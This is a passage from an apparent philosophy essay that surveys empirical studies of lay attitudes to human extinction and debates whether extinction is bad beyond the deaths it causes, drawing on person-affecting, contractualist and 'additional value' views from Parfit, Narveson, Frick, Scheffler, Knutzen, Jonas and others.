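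Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. 69 per cent of an American sample in 2022, 70 per cent of a Chinese sample in 2023, and 66 per cent of an American sample in 2024 said it would. Between 21 and 27 per cent of each sample called it neither good nor bad, and under 10 per cent called it good. The earlier study found that 78 per cent of Americans called extinction bad, but it offered no neutral answer. The American participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

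In one American sample, 63 per cent of people agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority when they were asked about that statement on its own. When another sample ranked it among eight social issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants in the first sample gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction this century, but said the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became the top priority. In a later experiment, thinking first about the death of a city of a million people roughly halved that threshold but did not change people's priorities. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences did not change their priorities either.

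Schubert and colleagues named no cause of extinction, and Coleman and colleagues mentioned advanced AI only in a list with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. So neither study shows whether people would judge extinction by a superintelligence more harshly because someone had built it.

Philosophers' opinions are even less well documented. Torres's call for participants, published on Daily Nous as *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* (2021), invited students and professors to answer about fifty questions, including whether a voluntary extinction or replacement by a new human species would change their verdict. Torres does not seem to have published the results. One commenter asked whether the statement "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" meant better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Another answered "neither agree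 nor disagree" to many items because they called for predictions nobody is qualified to make.

### What such judgements can show

A majority against Parfit is weaker evidence for the equivalence view than it looks. In the killing version, the first step involves 6.6 billion deaths, and the second involves 1.7 billion deaths plus the lost future. Someone who thought losing the future was as bad as four billion deaths would still call the first step greater, even though they hold a further-loss view and differ from Parfit only in giving the future less weight.

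The reminder about long-term consequences shows that some people had overlooked them. It was also one-sided, because it described what survival makes possible but added nothing about the experience of the dying. A similar reminder about bereaved parents might have lowered the figures again. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still chose the first step, so overlooking the long-term consequences explains only part of the disagreement with Parfit.

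People's beliefs about the future explain some of the rest. In a separate American sample of 183, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected better thought extinction worse. Participants' answers on whether adding a happy person makes the world better were close to the midpoint of the scale. The total view depends on the claim that it does, and nothing in the study suggests that most people hold this firmly. The large majorities in the very good future version suggest that many people will put the future first when its quality is guaranteed, but real decisions come with no such guarantee. Participants in this version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss rather than to the missing happiness.

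Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit, and Schubert and colleagues cautiously suggest that careful thought may lead people towards his view. But the test might also pick out people who are comfortable with arithmetic, and the dispute is about the use of arithmetic here. Participants committed to reducing existential risk agreed with Parfit almost unanimously, but this adds little support for his view. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, where many readers would already have met Parfit's argument, and some may have taken up the cause because it persuaded them.

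## Can people who are never born have a complaint?

Parfit's argument rests mostly on the people who will never exist if humanity ends. Person-affecting theorists think this is a mistake. They argue that a murder victim loses the rest of her life, but a child who is never conceived loses nothing, because there is no such person. If they are right, extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while humanity is dying out.

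### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the position was that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. In "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967), he argued that even utilitarians should accept it. They want us to increase people's happiness, and any increase has to be in some particular person's happiness. A couple who have a happy child have not increased the child's happiness, because the child did not exist beforehand and so was not less happy then. If they decide against having a child, they may regret it, but no child has missed out.

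Parfit gave the idea a more precise form in what he called the Narrow Person-Affecting Principle: one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, suggests that this principle may best explain the usual reaction to extinction, since people who picture it tend to picture painful deaths. For the people who would have come later, the argument runs:

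1. An outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in it.
2. If humanity ends now, the people who would have come later never exist.
3. So their absence does not make that outcome worse.

The argument that people who are never born have no complaint looks like Epicurus's argument that death does not harm the person who dies, but one can accept the first and still reject the second. On the deprivation account, we can compare the life a dead person had with a longer one, but we can't do this for someone who never lives, because they have no life to compare.

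On a strict view of this kind, extinction is bad only if the people now alive lose more welfare than they gain. Da Silva points out that they might gain overall. Suppose a drug tripled everyone's welfare but sterilised them and cut their remaining lives from forty years to fifteen. Each person would get the equivalent of forty-five ordinary years instead of forty, so the resulting extinction would count as an improvement.

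Narveson's neutrality also needs a limit, as the philosopher John Broome showed. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 10, or the same child with a welfare of 20. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then having no child is as good as either of the other options. Those two must then be equally good, which is absurd because the child is better off at 20. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) therefore argues for a restricted neutrality, on which a world with extra happy people is neither better nor worse than a world without them, provided that nobody else is affected and no available alternative would be better for the extra people.

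### The non-identity problem

Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, so almost any large policy eventually changes which people exist. Parfit saw that this is a problem for the narrow principle. Suppose we use up so many resources that people in 2300 have lives half as good as they could have been, though still worth living. If we had been more careful, different people would have been alive in 2300. Nobody who suffers from our waste would have been better off without it, so under the narrow principle we have made nothing worse for the people of 2300. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and most of them think the reasoning is wrong somewhere.

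In his last paper, published after his death, Parfit proposed a Wide Person-Affecting Principle. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that, under this principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited people, even if the two groups are different. Parfit also thought that coming into existence with a good life is good for a person, even if it isn't better for them than never existing. The wide principle explains what is wrong with wasting resources, but it also counts the loss that the narrow principle excluded. Extinction gives no benefit to the people who would have come later, so anyone who accepts the wide principle has a further-loss view.

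A person-affecting theorist who wants to condemn the waste but stay neutral about extinction must hold that it matters how well off future people are, but not whether any exist.

### The asymmetry

Most attempts at such a view start from a pair of judgements known as the asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states it for a choice between creating nobody and creating some extra people, with no effect on anyone else. If the extra people would certainly have bad lives, we ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but don't have to.

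The usual defence of the asymmetry is that a child born into a life of constant pain exists to complain about what we did, whereas a happy child we decided not to have does not. The asymmetry is therefore a much weaker claim than Benatar's view that coming into existence is always a harm.

Jeff McMahan, who helped make the asymmetry famous, came to doubt its second half. As Roberts explains his argument, the miserable child and the happy child both matter for their own sakes, and both have a great deal at stake. So if a possible child's misery is a reason against creating it, a possible child's happiness should be a reason in favour.

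Roberts agrees with most of this. She accepts that merely possible people matter, and even that a happy life is better for a person than never existing. But she thinks only some of their losses matter. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world where it lives, but the happy child's loss of a life doesn't count, because the child doesn't exist in the world where it misses out. This fits the common belief that people have no duty to have children but must treat them well if they do, though it may seem too convenient.

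One objection to the asymmetry is that it could imply that humanity ought to die out. Any large future population will include some miserable people, and their misery would count against creating them, while everyone else's happiness would not count in favor. Thomas discusses a small version of this problem. Adam, who stands for the present generation, has a good life worth 10. We can either add nobody or add three people: Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad, at −1. Only Abel would have a complaint, so it seems that we should add nobody.

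Thomas is not convinced. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Eve's and Cain's happiness can't oblige us to create them, but it may make creating all three permissible. Mogensen also argues in "Do not go gentle" that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

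If future happiness can justify creating some miserable people, perhaps it can also justify making existing people worse off. Suppose Eve, Cain and Abel would all have good lives, but adding them would lower Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. On what Thomas calls a hard view, we ought not to add them, while on a soft view either choice is permissible. The hard view is difficult to accept when applied to the future of humanity, because the present generation would have to let humanity end if continuing it would leave them even slightly worse off overall.

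Critics often test the asymmetry by asking whether it would be better for humanity to survive or go extinct, and they take the obvious answer, that survival is better, as a refutation. According to Knutsson (2015), the philosopher Christopher Meacham objected that such thought experiments bring in irrelevant intuitions. Someone who is horrified by an empty world may be thinking of the killing or the end of music, rather than of happy people who were never born.

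### When the future is uncertain

Parents can't be certain that a child will have a good life. Suppose a child has a 99 per cent chance of a life worth 50 points and a 1 per cent chance of a life worth −50. If only the possible misery counted, the expected value of having the child would be −0.5, and it would be wrong to have children even when the odds were this good.

Thomas avoids this result by adding up the good and bad prospects before applying the asymmetry. He sketches a complete theory for choices between two outcomes, A and B, where A contains at least as many people as B:

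case for choosing A = G + M + X

- G is the total gain to people who exist in both outcomes.
- M compares people who exist in only one of the outcomes. It is the gain in welfare from having A's people instead of B's, for as many people as the two outcomes can match.
- X covers the extra people in A. It is their total welfare if that is negative, and zero if it is positive.

When outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses the expected number of people and their expected welfare. The child's expected welfare is 49 points, so X is zero and the parents may do as they like.

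Let A be survival and B the sudden extinction of everyone alive. G is the 330 billion years of life that the living would lose. M is zero, because nobody new is born after the extinction. If we expect the future to be good on the whole, X is also zero, so even Sagan's 500 trillion future people add nothing to the case for survival. But if we expect it to be bad, X can be large and negative. Those 500 trillion people would live 35,000 trillion years between them. If their lives were on average only a hundred-thousandth as bad as an ordinary life is good, X would be about −350 billion years. That would outweigh G, and the theory would favour extinction.

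M can also make the future dominate the calculation. Suppose humanity will survive anyway, and a policy would replace one set of 500 trillion future people with another set whose lives are 1 per cent better. M would then be about 350 trillion years, roughly a thousand times what the living would lose in a sudden extinction. So we can't ignore the far future even if we accept the asymmetry. Thomas concludes that many views of this kind would require sacrifices from the present generation, especially to reduce the number and severity of bad lives to come. However, it is hard to see why slightly improving future lives should matter so much if it doesn't matter whether anyone lives them.

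The theory is also about what we ought to do, and someone can accept the asymmetry about duties but not about outcomes. Mogensen finds it much more plausible as a claim about duties, and thinks it very hard to defend the view that creating happy people doesn't make an outcome better. Someone who agrees with him can say that we don't owe it to the unborn to create them but that a world without them would be far worse, which is a further-loss view. A person-affecting theorist needs the more doubtful claim about outcomes to reach the equivalence view.

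### How long might people now alive live?

Even on person-affecting views, the far future may be relevant to extinction, because some people alive today may live to see it. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that for some people now alive, most of the welfare they can expect lies more than a hundred years away.

Their simplest example is a treatment that stops ageing. In 2019 a thirty-year-old American had a 0.13 per cent chance of dying within the year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about another 770 years on average (1/0.0013), with a 27 per cent chance of living another thousand. If the chance of getting the treatment is above 8 per cent, a thirty-year-old would, on average, live more years after the next century than during it.

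This would make the sudden case much worse for its victims. If everyone alive had a one in ten chance of getting the treatment, and would otherwise live forty more years, they could expect 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 770 = 113 more years each. The total loss would then be about 940 billion years instead of 330 billion. A one in a thousand chance of living a million years would give each person 1,000 expected years. The whole population would then lose 8.3 trillion years, nearly as much as the 9 trillion that future people would lose on the cautious estimate.

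Stopping ageing would not give anyone a million years, because accidents would kill people long before then. For that, Gustafsson and Kosonen turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. They grant that the simulation might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would change over time, and a mind in the year 500,000 might have little to do with the person who entered the scanner. On one natural way of counting, a future year matters to you now in proportion to how much of your psychology survives until then. If a fraction w survives from each year to the next, an endless simulation is worth

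w ÷ (1 − w) years of life at full value

If 99 per cent is retained each year, living for ever is worth only 99 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore rely more on copying. They argue that if many simulations of you would each continue your life, all of their welfare is good for you, so the total could grow without limit. Anyone who doubts that having a thousand copies is a thousand times as good as having one will reject this step.

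They claim only that a small chance of so much life can dominate the expected total, not that any of these technologies is likely to work. Their argument therefore faces the same objection as Bostrom's figures, that tiny chances of huge benefits should not decide everything. The objection applies much less to the anti-ageing argument, which requires a chance of 8 per cent rather than a tiny one.

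But Gustafsson and Kosonen note that someone with this stake in the future should be more willing to take existential risks with AI, because faster progress might bring life extension in time to save them.

### Finneron-Burns's four reasons

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks what would make it wrong to cause human extinction or let it happen, whereas the discussion so far has been about what makes an outcome worse. She relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for their own individual reasons, so they can't combine their complaints into a larger one. They also can't appeal to impersonal values, such as the value of a rainforest apart from anyone's interest in it.

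Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong.

**It would prevent millions of people from being born.** She rejects this reason because we can wrong only someone who did, does or will exist. We test a principle by asking what burdens it would place on people in various positions. If a principle allows us not to create someone, and we don't create them, they never exist and so never bear a burden. She adds, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, that existence is a precondition for having interests, not itself an interest, so never existing can't be against anyone's interests.

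**Extinction would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.** This loss is impersonal, so it can't be a ground for rejecting a principle. A musician forced to live without music would have a personal complaint, but after extinction nobody would be left to live without music.

**It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.** She accepts this reason because everyone alive has an obvious objection to a principle that lets others kill or torture them.

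**It would involve psychological traumas.** She admits this one too, because the people who suffer the traumas exist. The traumas might include the despair that Scheffler predicts in a last generation and the grief of people who wanted children and could not have them.

So extinctions can differ completely in how wrong they are. Poisoning everyone in their sleep would wrong every person alive, even if nobody felt anything, because each would have a complaint about dying. Secretly sterilising everyone would kill nobody, but it would wrong people who wanted children and anyone who despaired at the prospect of extinction. If everyone freely decided not to have children and lived out their lives contentedly, nobody would have a complaint.

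On this view, each victim of extinction has the same complaint she would have if half the world survived, so extinction is mass murder on the largest possible scale, and ending the species adds no further wrong. If Parfit's war killed everyone instead of 99 per cent of people, there would be complaints from the 83 million additional people killed, but none from the 500 trillion who would never be born.

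### Beard and Kaczmarek's reply

Beard and Kaczmarek agree with Finneron-Burns that extinction would wrong existing people, but deny that contractualism rules out complaints from people who are never born.

They reject the familiar argument that the unborn have a complaint because never existing is equivalent to a life of zero welfare. On that view, we would harm every possible person we failed to create as much as if we had removed all the value from a happy life. Nearly everything we do affects who will exist, so some possible person could object to almost any principle. In an earlier paper, Finneron-Burns warned that even everyday activities would be wrong on this account.

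Beard and Kaczmarek base their own proposal on Parfit's idea that existence can be good for a person without being better for them. They argue that we have an interest in receiving benefits, as well as the interest in avoiding burdens that Finneron-Burns recognizes. If we could create someone who would have a good life and don't, we have not burdened them, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek think this can justify rejecting a principle. They place the objection in the outcome where the person exists and is glad to be alive, so nobody has to complain from non-existence.

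They also answer the claim that existence is not an interest. They suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that we wrong a child by creating it for a life of agony. If so, a benefit or burden can matter even when it comes from being created. People have an interest in having the kind of life they would lead, rather than in existing as such.

Beard and Kaczmarek address the worry that the unborn would have complaints about everything. They reply that these complaints need not be as strong as ours. A contractualist could give priority to making existing people better off and give less weight to the benefit of being created.

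Beard and Kaczmarek's best argument is the comparison with the miserable child, but Roberts's distinction weakens it. The miserable child exists in the outcome it objects to, whereas the happy person they describe exists only if we create them, and then has nothing to complain about. A contractualist who thinks a complaint must come from someone who exists in the outcome they object to can therefore condemn creating the miserable child without admitting any complaint from the unborn. But Scanlon's two restrictions don't settle whether complaints must meet this condition, so Finneron-Burns has to defend it separately. Beard and Kaczmarek claim little more than that, since they say excluding the unborn is one of several legitimate positions for a contractualist.

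Even if people who are never born can have a complaint, it might not be strong enough to make a chosen extinction wrong. Most people think that a couple who don't want a child may choose not to have one, so the priority given to existing people must be strong enough to protect that choice. But a possible child's complaint is no stronger when other couples are childless too, and Scanlon's contractualism does not add complaints together. A priority that protects one couple therefore protects every couple, and a whole generation could refuse to have children without wronging anyone. To agree with Sidgwick that universal refusal would be a crime while individual refusal is not, a contractualist would have to add complaints together or find some other objection.

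In the same paper, Beard and Kaczmarek criticise the philosopher Johann Frick, another contractualist who sets aside the happiness of people who are never born. One of his arguments, taken from Broome, is that we judge the value of safer roads by counting the lives saved and ignoring the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that we may ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. When we do know something, as with genetic screening to prevent disabilities, we count the effects on people not yet born. This example helps their case less than they suggest, because someone who accepts the asymmetry can also care how well off future people are.

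### The five cases

The table shows the implications for the five cases. The middle column uses the narrow principle, which gives no weight to future happiness. In the asteroid case, extinction has a natural cause, and in the successor case, AI systems continue a civilisation after humans are gone.

| Case | How bad is it on the narrow principle? | Who has a complaint, according to Finneron-Burns's argument? |
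|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Extremely bad, because everyone alive loses decades or more | Everyone killed |
| Week-long | Worse than the sudden case, by the amount of suffering | Everyone killed, about the pain and terror as well as the death |
| Asteroid | As bad as the deaths and suffering it causes | Nobody, unless someone could have prevented it and did not |
| Childless | Not bad, if the last people live as well as they otherwise would have | Nobody, if they choose freely and are not traumatised |
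| Successor | As bad as whatever happens to the humans | Any humans whom the change kills or traumatises |

The sudden and childless cases both end with no humans left, but the sudden case is among the worst things that could happen, while the childless case may be neither bad nor wrong.

The "if" in the childless row matters because people who despaired at being the last would have worse lives, and so would have a complaint. They might also lose years of life if a shrinking population developed anti-ageing treatments too late, although a superintelligence could presumably do that research itself.

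Suppose instead that the last generation were better off. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone who takes it as happy as they can be, but infertile. In Roberts's version, everyone alive has a welfare of 10 if they all take the pill. If many of them refuse it, humanity continues, but everyone now alive has only 8. McMahan thinks taking the pill would be bad, and that any explanation of why must refer to the people who would never live. According to the narrow principle, taking it is better, because it benefits everyone alive and harms nobody. A hard version of the asymmetry requires taking it, while a soft version permits either choice.

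McMahan considers extinction the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts finds that troubling, because avoiding extinction could then justify making existing people's lives much worse. But many people will find it just as hard to believe that humanity ought to end itself to raise the welfare of everyone now alive from 8 to 10.

Under the narrow principle, the happiness of AI successors also wouldn't make extinction any better, for the same reason that the absence of happy future people doesn't make it worse. Under the asymmetry, however, creating successors who suffered would be a further wrong.

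## Does humanity have value beyond the welfare of its members?

Someone can think a contented generation should refuse Glover's pill without appealing to the happiness of people who are never born. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them, but he still hoped humanity would continue, because its history struck him as an exciting story with long endeavours still unfinished. He regarded this as a personal preference that he could not defend on principle. Several philosophers have since tried to find a principle that supports it. They all hold further-loss views, but the loss they have in mind is distinct from anyone's suffering and from the missing happiness of future people.

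### Humanity as something to cherish

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake, whatever use it may be to anyone. According to Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, he points to our unique capacities for complex language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and to our sense of history. His argument runs:

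1. Humanity has final value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do.
2. The right response to such a thing includes a disposition to ensure that it survives.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Other considerations can defeat this reason, for example if future lives would be very bad. The argument also does not imply that a larger population is better. Frick thinks we have a reason to make humanity last but no reason to make it more numerous, just as someone who cherishes the Great Sphinx wants it to survive without wanting more sphinxes. On the total view, by contrast, it is equally good for trillions of happy people to all live at once and then die out as for the same number of equally happy people to live spread over a long history.

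Finneron-Burns objects that people, unlike the Sphinx, die and need replacing. We can cherish individual humans without creating any more of them, but humanity will then end. Cherishing humanity as a whole is more like cherishing a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. We then have to create some people after all, and it is unclear how many would be enough. Frick can accept this, because loving a forest gives someone a reason to replace its dead trees but not to plant the next field as well.

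The harder question is what has to survive. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. She also imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, so that *Homo sapiens* survives without complex language, art or science. Many people would say that humanity had ended in both cases. Frick himself describes a series of generations that each start from scratch, unaware that anyone came before them, and he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. These cases suggest that the final value belongs to human abilities and culture more than to the species, which leaves open whether AI systems could carry them on.

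Handfield, in *A good exit*, doubts that it is better in itself for a species to last longer. He compares a population the size of New York's that dies out quickly with one the size of Swindon's, an English town, that lasts far longer. Every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and neither population ends horribly. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, whereas Frick's view seems to imply that it is better. The case is hard to judge because a longer history would normally bring more discoveries and richer traditions. If we assume it brings neither, the extra centuries are much less appealing. That counts against Frick's view, since it suggests that duration matters mainly because of what people do with it.

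On Frick's view, the sudden and childless cases destroy the same thing. We have a reason to postpone the end for as long as humanity can flourish, but the childless case postpones it by only about 120 years, which is very little if humanity could otherwise have lasted for millions. Pain and early death make the sudden and week-long cases worse, but these wrongs are separate from the loss of humanity.

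### Wanting what we value to last

Besides his thought experiments about doomsday and infertility, Scheffler argues that valuing something, such as a friendship or a language, partly means wanting it to continue. Most of what we value can continue only if there are people, and many of us value humanity itself. So our existing attachments give us reasons to want humanity to survive. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler added in 2018 that the value of humanity gives us further reasons that do not depend on attachment, which brings him close to Frick.

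G. A. Cohen defended a similar conservatism. He thought we have some reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Someone who agrees with Cohen can regret the end of humanity without believing we are the most valuable beings there could be.

One difficulty for Scheffler's account is that attachments vary. A misanthrope who cares for nothing human would have none of the reasons that depend on attachment, and a whole society could lose them by losing interest in its own traditions. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, also objects that the account gives no importance to progress as such. If all we want is for the things we value to last, it wouldn't matter if culture stopped developing.

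It is also doubtful whether human creations are worth preserving when nobody is left to enjoy them. Handfield imagines that a meteorite is about to wipe out humanity. In one version, it also destroys the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence. In the other, the paintings outlast humanity by some years, but one person first has to suffer something like a hard kick in the shins. He finds it very difficult to believe that the paintings' survival would be worth the kick. This is a good objection to valuing unseen paintings, but a much weaker objection to Scheffler's view, because he mainly wants a way of life to survive, which requires people to live it.

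On the attachment argument, a sudden extinction frustrates the hopes of almost everyone at once. A childless extinction could frustrate as many people's hopes, or hardly any if people stopped having children because they no longer cared what came after them. Timing also matters, because if human culture changes beyond recognition over ten thousand years, its end will destroy little that we are attached to now, though the people alive then will have their own attachments.

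### Unfinished business

Knutzen turns Bennett's hope into an argument about projects that take many generations:

1. Humanity has begun some projects whose goals are worth reaching.
2. Reaching these goals, or getting closer to them, would be good even apart from the welfare it brought.
3. Extinction any time soon would prevent this.
4. So extinction soon would be bad in at least this way.

His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He thinks we are very unlikely to be near the limit of what we can discover, because physicists worked out relativity and quantum mechanics only about a century ago, while our ancestors took roughly a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next.

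Knutzen distinguishes progress-value, the value of moving towards a worthwhile goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going. He assumes that art has no goal that humanity could complete, though it may be worth continuing. He also denies that the pursuit of justice is a reason to avoid extinction. If humanity continues, we should make sure that nobody goes hungry, but that is no reason for humanity to continue. The chance of finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason.

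Knutzen separates progress from welfare by comparing two futures with the same average welfare. One lasts longer and contains more total happiness, but people achieve little in it. The other is shorter, but humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Anyone drawn to the shorter future seems to care about something besides total happiness. Knutzen calls this value meaningfulness, but does not say how much it should weigh against welfare.

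Knutzen considers the objection that scientific progress might seem pointless if it made nobody better off. The objection compares it to people arranging themselves so that their lamps form a beautiful pattern when seen from space, which is pointless if nobody will ever see the pattern and nobody gains from taking part. Knutzen replies that this assumes that only welfare matters, which is the point in dispute. He adds that science aims at something worth having, and that people can find meaning in contributing to it. His reply is fairly convincing, because people would possess the understanding that science produces, while the pattern of lights would mean nothing to anyone. But on some theories of welfare, understanding is itself good for the person who has it, so part of the value he describes would be welfare.

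The philosopher James Lenman doubted that an early end would be tragic for humanity in the way that dying young is for a person. If we disappear tomorrow, he wrote, today will turn out to have been our species' old age. He thought the comparison requires seeing history as having a goal, which few people still do. Knutzen avoids this requirement by relying only on goals that people have actually adopted. It follows that if humanity had never adopted such goals, or had achieved them all, its extinction would involve no loss of this kind. He accepts this because he offers the argument as only part of the explanation for why extinction is bad.

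Timing therefore matters more to Knutzen than to Frick. A sudden extinction this year would stop science midway, while extinction after science was complete would lose no progress-value. Handfield cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who goes further and suggests that continuing past the peak can make things worse. Hurka observed that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, even though other boxers would have been proud of them. If a long human decline would similarly make human history worse, an earlier end could be better.

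The manner of extinction matters because it determines how much time is left. In the childless case, the last people born could work until they were sixty-five, so research could go on for decades, though with ever fewer researchers. With a superintelligence to help them, they might finish much of it. On this view, the childless case could be much less bad than the sudden one even if nobody minded dying. The week-long case is no better than the sudden one, because people in agony could not complete a science in a week.

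### What we might owe the dead

In "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity end could wrong people who are already dead. Their argument starts from the sacrifices that earlier generations made:

1. Many past people made grave sacrifices for the sake of future generations and humanity's long-term future.
2. These sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.
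3. We would wrong the people who made them if we allowed their sacrifices to be for nothing.
4. So we would wrong them by failing to ensure that humanity continues.

If they are right, someone has a complaint even when a whole generation freely chooses to have no children. For example, a woman who died resisting a tyrant so that her descendants could live in freedom might have a complaint against them if they all chose to have no children.

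In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) argues that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous. If people gave their lives to end a disease, we might realise the benefits simply by living without the disease, or we might also have to create more people who can live without it. Only the second reading supports a duty to continue the species. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence and that such benefits are important. If she is right, the argument depends on a disputed claim about people who do not yet exist, even though it seemed to rest on what we owe the dead.

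We also don't know how far into the future the dead wanted their sacrifices to help people. Many were probably thinking of their children and grandchildren, who have already benefited. Knutzen is sceptical of such backward-looking reasons, and his own argument doesn't depend on them. Acting on them may also mean honouring sunk costs, like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Handfield suggests a more favourable interpretation, on which redeeming an earlier generation's sacrifice counts as a benefit to that generation.

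On this argument, the childless case may be worse than an asteroid that nobody could have stopped, even though the last generation would suffer less. The asteroid would leave past sacrifices unfulfilled, but the last generation would not have betrayed anyone. In the childless case, people who could have continued humanity decide against it, so they may wrong the dead. The dead's complaint does not clearly weaken with time. Older sacrifices may already have achieved their aims, but each new generation that gives something up for the distant future adds to what later generations owe.

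### Responsibility and reason

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that humanity has a duty to exist that comes before any duty to particular people. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for anything. He thought that anyone with this capacity must first of all preserve the existence of responsibility, and so must ensure that humans who can exercise it continue to exist. In his view, we owe this to what he called the idea of man, so his argument does not depend on whether people who are never born could have a complaint.

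Jonas accepted that an individual may sometimes have a right to suicide but held that humanity never does. His view would therefore forbid the childless case even if it were painless and everyone agreed to it. He also held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, whatever the possible gain. No date would make extinction acceptable, because the work of being responsible is never complete. Bare survival would not be enough, because the victims of Finneron-Burns's virus could not be responsible for anything.

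The weak point in Jonas's argument is the step from having responsibilities to having to perpetuate them. We ought to keep our promises, but we don't have to make more promises just so that there are more to keep. Similarly, if nobody existed, nobody would be failing to meet a responsibility. Jonas tried to justify this step with a theory of nature, on which it is better in itself that beings with purposes exist than that none do. Many philosophers reject inferences from how nature is to what we ought to do.

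On a related view, which is based on rational activity instead of responsibility, postponing extinction matters if it keeps rational activity going. Clifton considers this alternative to the utilitarian view in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* and regretfully rejects it.

He starts from two objections to utilitarianism. The first is Narveson's view that we should be neutral about making happy people. The second is that it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, and total happiness doesn't explain why. As in the repugnant conclusion, a dystopia with enough people could contain more happiness than a utopia, so utilitarians would have to regret losing the dystopia more.

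According to Clifton, similar objections apply more strongly to the rational-activity view. We have reason to help people become rational, for instance by educating children, but this doesn't give us reason to create people so that they can reason. The view also does no better at explaining the contrast between utopia and dystopia. People in a dystopia reason too, as when prisoners plan escapes and guards plan to stop them, and a crowded dystopia could contain more reasoning than a small utopia. Defenders might say that only reasoning which responds well to moral reasons has value. That would explain the contrast, but the difference in value would then seem to come mostly from justice.

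On this view, a slow extinction is better than a sudden one only because people keep thinking for a few more decades. Whether they are in pain or have agreed to die out doesn't directly affect how much is lost.

### How much could the extra value weigh?

Fanciullo groups the views of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard as "additional value" views, because they appeal to something besides the welfare of future people. He argues that their defenders can't plausibly explain how much weight this additional consideration has, and that welfare alone better explains our reasons to prevent extinction.

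His argument uses the series of futures described earlier, which runs from one where every life is barely bad to one where every life is barely good. Count a barely good life as +1 point, a barely bad one as −1, and extinction as 0. If survival has an additional value V, then:

survival is better than extinction when total welfare + V > 0

If a population has equal numbers of good lives, worth one point each, and bad lives, worth minus one, its total welfare is zero. Replacing a good life with a bad one lowers the total by two points. If humanity's additional value, V, is a million points, survival and extinction become equally good after half a million replacements, and any more make survival worse. Fanciullo asks what could justify that number instead of any other. If defenders reply that humanity has additional value only when total welfare isn't negative, he thinks they leave that value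 almost no role, because it would decide between survival and extinction only when total welfare was exactly zero.

Defenders could also say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Derek Parfit illustrated this relation with Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have changed this. Fanciullo replies that some future in the series must be the first that is definitely worse than extinction, and any choice of that point looks arbitrary.

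A conditional value could matter a great deal, contrary to his claim that it would amount to almost nothing. Even if it has little effect on whether extinction is worse than survival, it can greatly affect how much worse. Suppose future welfare will total 100 points and humanity's additional value is 10,000. Extinction then loses 10,100 points instead of 100, so preventing it would justify far larger sacrifices. But under a strict condition, one life turning slightly bad could eliminate all 10,000 points. Defenders could avoid this by letting the additional value shrink gradually as lives get worse, though they would then have to say how quickly.

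Anyone who cares about more than one kind of good has trouble weighing them against each other. Nobody can say exactly how much pain it is worth suffering to finish a great novel, but we don't conclude that novels have no value apart from pleasure. Fanciullo has shown that defenders of additional values should give at least a rough idea of how much those values matter. Without one, it is hard to tell how much these values add to the case for preventing extinction.

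### Could there be a good time to end?

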